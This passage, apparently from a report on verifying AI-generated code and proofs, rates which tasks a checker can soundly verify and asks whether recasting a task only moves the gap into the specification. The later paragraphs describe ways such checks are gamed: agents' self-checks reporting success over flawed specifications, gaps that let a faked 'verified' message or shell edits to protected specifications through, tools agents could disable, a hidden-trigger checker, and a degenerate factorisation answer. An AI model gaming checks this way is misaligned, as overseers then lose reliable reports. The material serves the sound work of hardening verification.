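None of these checks can test a requirement stated only in ordinary language. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a verifier receives only the specification, so it can't detect what the writer left out, as in the sorting example.

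Some qualities, such as readability, have no exact definition. A program can count the lines in a leap-year function or measure how deeply its conditions are nested, but neither measurement shows whether a colleague would understand it. A search that rewards short functions may therefore find one that is hard to read.

Claims about the physical world depend on assumptions that a program can't confirm by calculation. The blog post *Automation and Validation* describes software proven to prevent aircraft collisions if both aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The proof was valid, but real aircraft don't meet those conditions.

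The table applies these distinctions to specific tasks. "Sound" means a wrong candidate can pass only if a small checker has a bug. "Nearly sound" means a pass also depends on a large trusted base or a numerical tolerance. "Partial" means ordinary wrong candidates can pass. Each rating applies only to what the check covers.

| Task | What is checked | What remains unchecked | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
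| Factorise a number | The product, and that both factors exceed 1 | Whether the factors are prime | Sound |
| Multiply 4 × 4 matrices with fewer multiplications | All 4,096 coefficients | Speed on a real computer | Sound |
| Show that a formula has no solution | Every step of the proof, with a verified checker | Whether the formula expresses the original question | Sound |
| Identify leap years from 1 to 9999 | Every year in the range | Later years and readability | Sound |
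| Find a large cap set | Every pair of lists | Whether a larger set exists | Sound |
| Find a MAX-4-CUT gadget | Every combination of values | The general proof that uses the gadget | Sound |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Every step of the proof | Whether the statement says what people meant | Nearly sound |
| Speed up a program, with a proof of equivalence | Agreement with the old program on all permitted inputs | Mistakes in the old program | Nearly sound |
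| Pack circles, using approximate arithmetic | Overlaps larger than the tolerance | Smaller overlaps | Nearly sound |
| Fix a software bug | The behaviour that the tests exercise | All other behaviour | Partial |
| Write a bin-packing rule | Its performance on sample items | Its performance on other items | Partial |
| Prevent aircraft collisions | Behaviour in a mathematical model | Whether the model matches real flight | Partial |

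### Does recasting a task only move the gap?

People disagree about how many tasks could move up this table. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that people could express most of what they care about mathematically, including feelings and relationships. The verifier would then check the answer, and people would only have to check the question. For example, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and takes far less work to check than its extremely long proof. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of options, from a few tests that clear up likely misunderstandings to complete specifications, with the choice depending on how reliable the software must be.

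Nagda and colleagues' work on approximation shows how recasting a task can extend what a search can do. For one problem, they wanted networks with unusually large *cuts*, meaning divisions into two groups with many links between them. The time needed to find a network's largest cut grows exponentially with the network's size. They therefore had the search produce a cut along with each network, which gave the verifier a certificate it could check quickly. The same approach worked for a related problem about large sets of points with no links between them, where one of their networks had 163 points. Earlier networks for these problems had at most 12 points.

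For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, recasting took much more human work. Earlier proofs analysed the gadget together with everything around it, so the researchers had to reorganise the argument to let a program score the gadget alone. AlphaEvolve then found a smaller gadget, which showed that getting within about 0.9% of the shortest route is hard, compared with about 0.86% previously.

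The opposing view is that recasting only moves the gap into the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as models get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes translating what people want into the right specification. Philipp's project gives the most detailed evidence that errors collect in the specification. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. One specification, which defined the meaning of an internal language used by the program verifier Verus, failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own checks reported full success every time. One fault let a false claim pass because two programs split the same text into symbols differently.

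Philipp also planted defects to test the system. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools around them had six gaps. One gap let a changed output function print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected. Another let ordinary shell commands alter a specification that agents were not supposed to edit. After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but they still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could in principle disable them.

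A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The one for Philipp's LRAT checker requires only that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. A checker could satisfy this and still secretly copy its input elsewhere or reject valid proofs whenever a hidden trigger appeared.

Recasting a task does move the gap, but it can also leave people with less to review. The rule for leap years is one sentence and stays the same however many programs the search proposes, so people can review it once, test it on years they know, and reuse it. Similarly, a reviewed specification for checking satisfiability proofs works for every formula. The benefit is smaller when the specification is nearly as long as the program, as it may be for an app with hundreds of special cases, because people then have almost as much to review as if they checked the program itself.

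Even a short specification is unsafe if it has a gap. The factorisation check needs only two or three conditions, but omitting one that excludes 1 as a factor lets a search answer every target with 1 times the target. People can find such a gap far more easily in a few lines than in a thousand, provided they write the specification themselves and finalise it before the search begins, so that the search can't make the problem easier.
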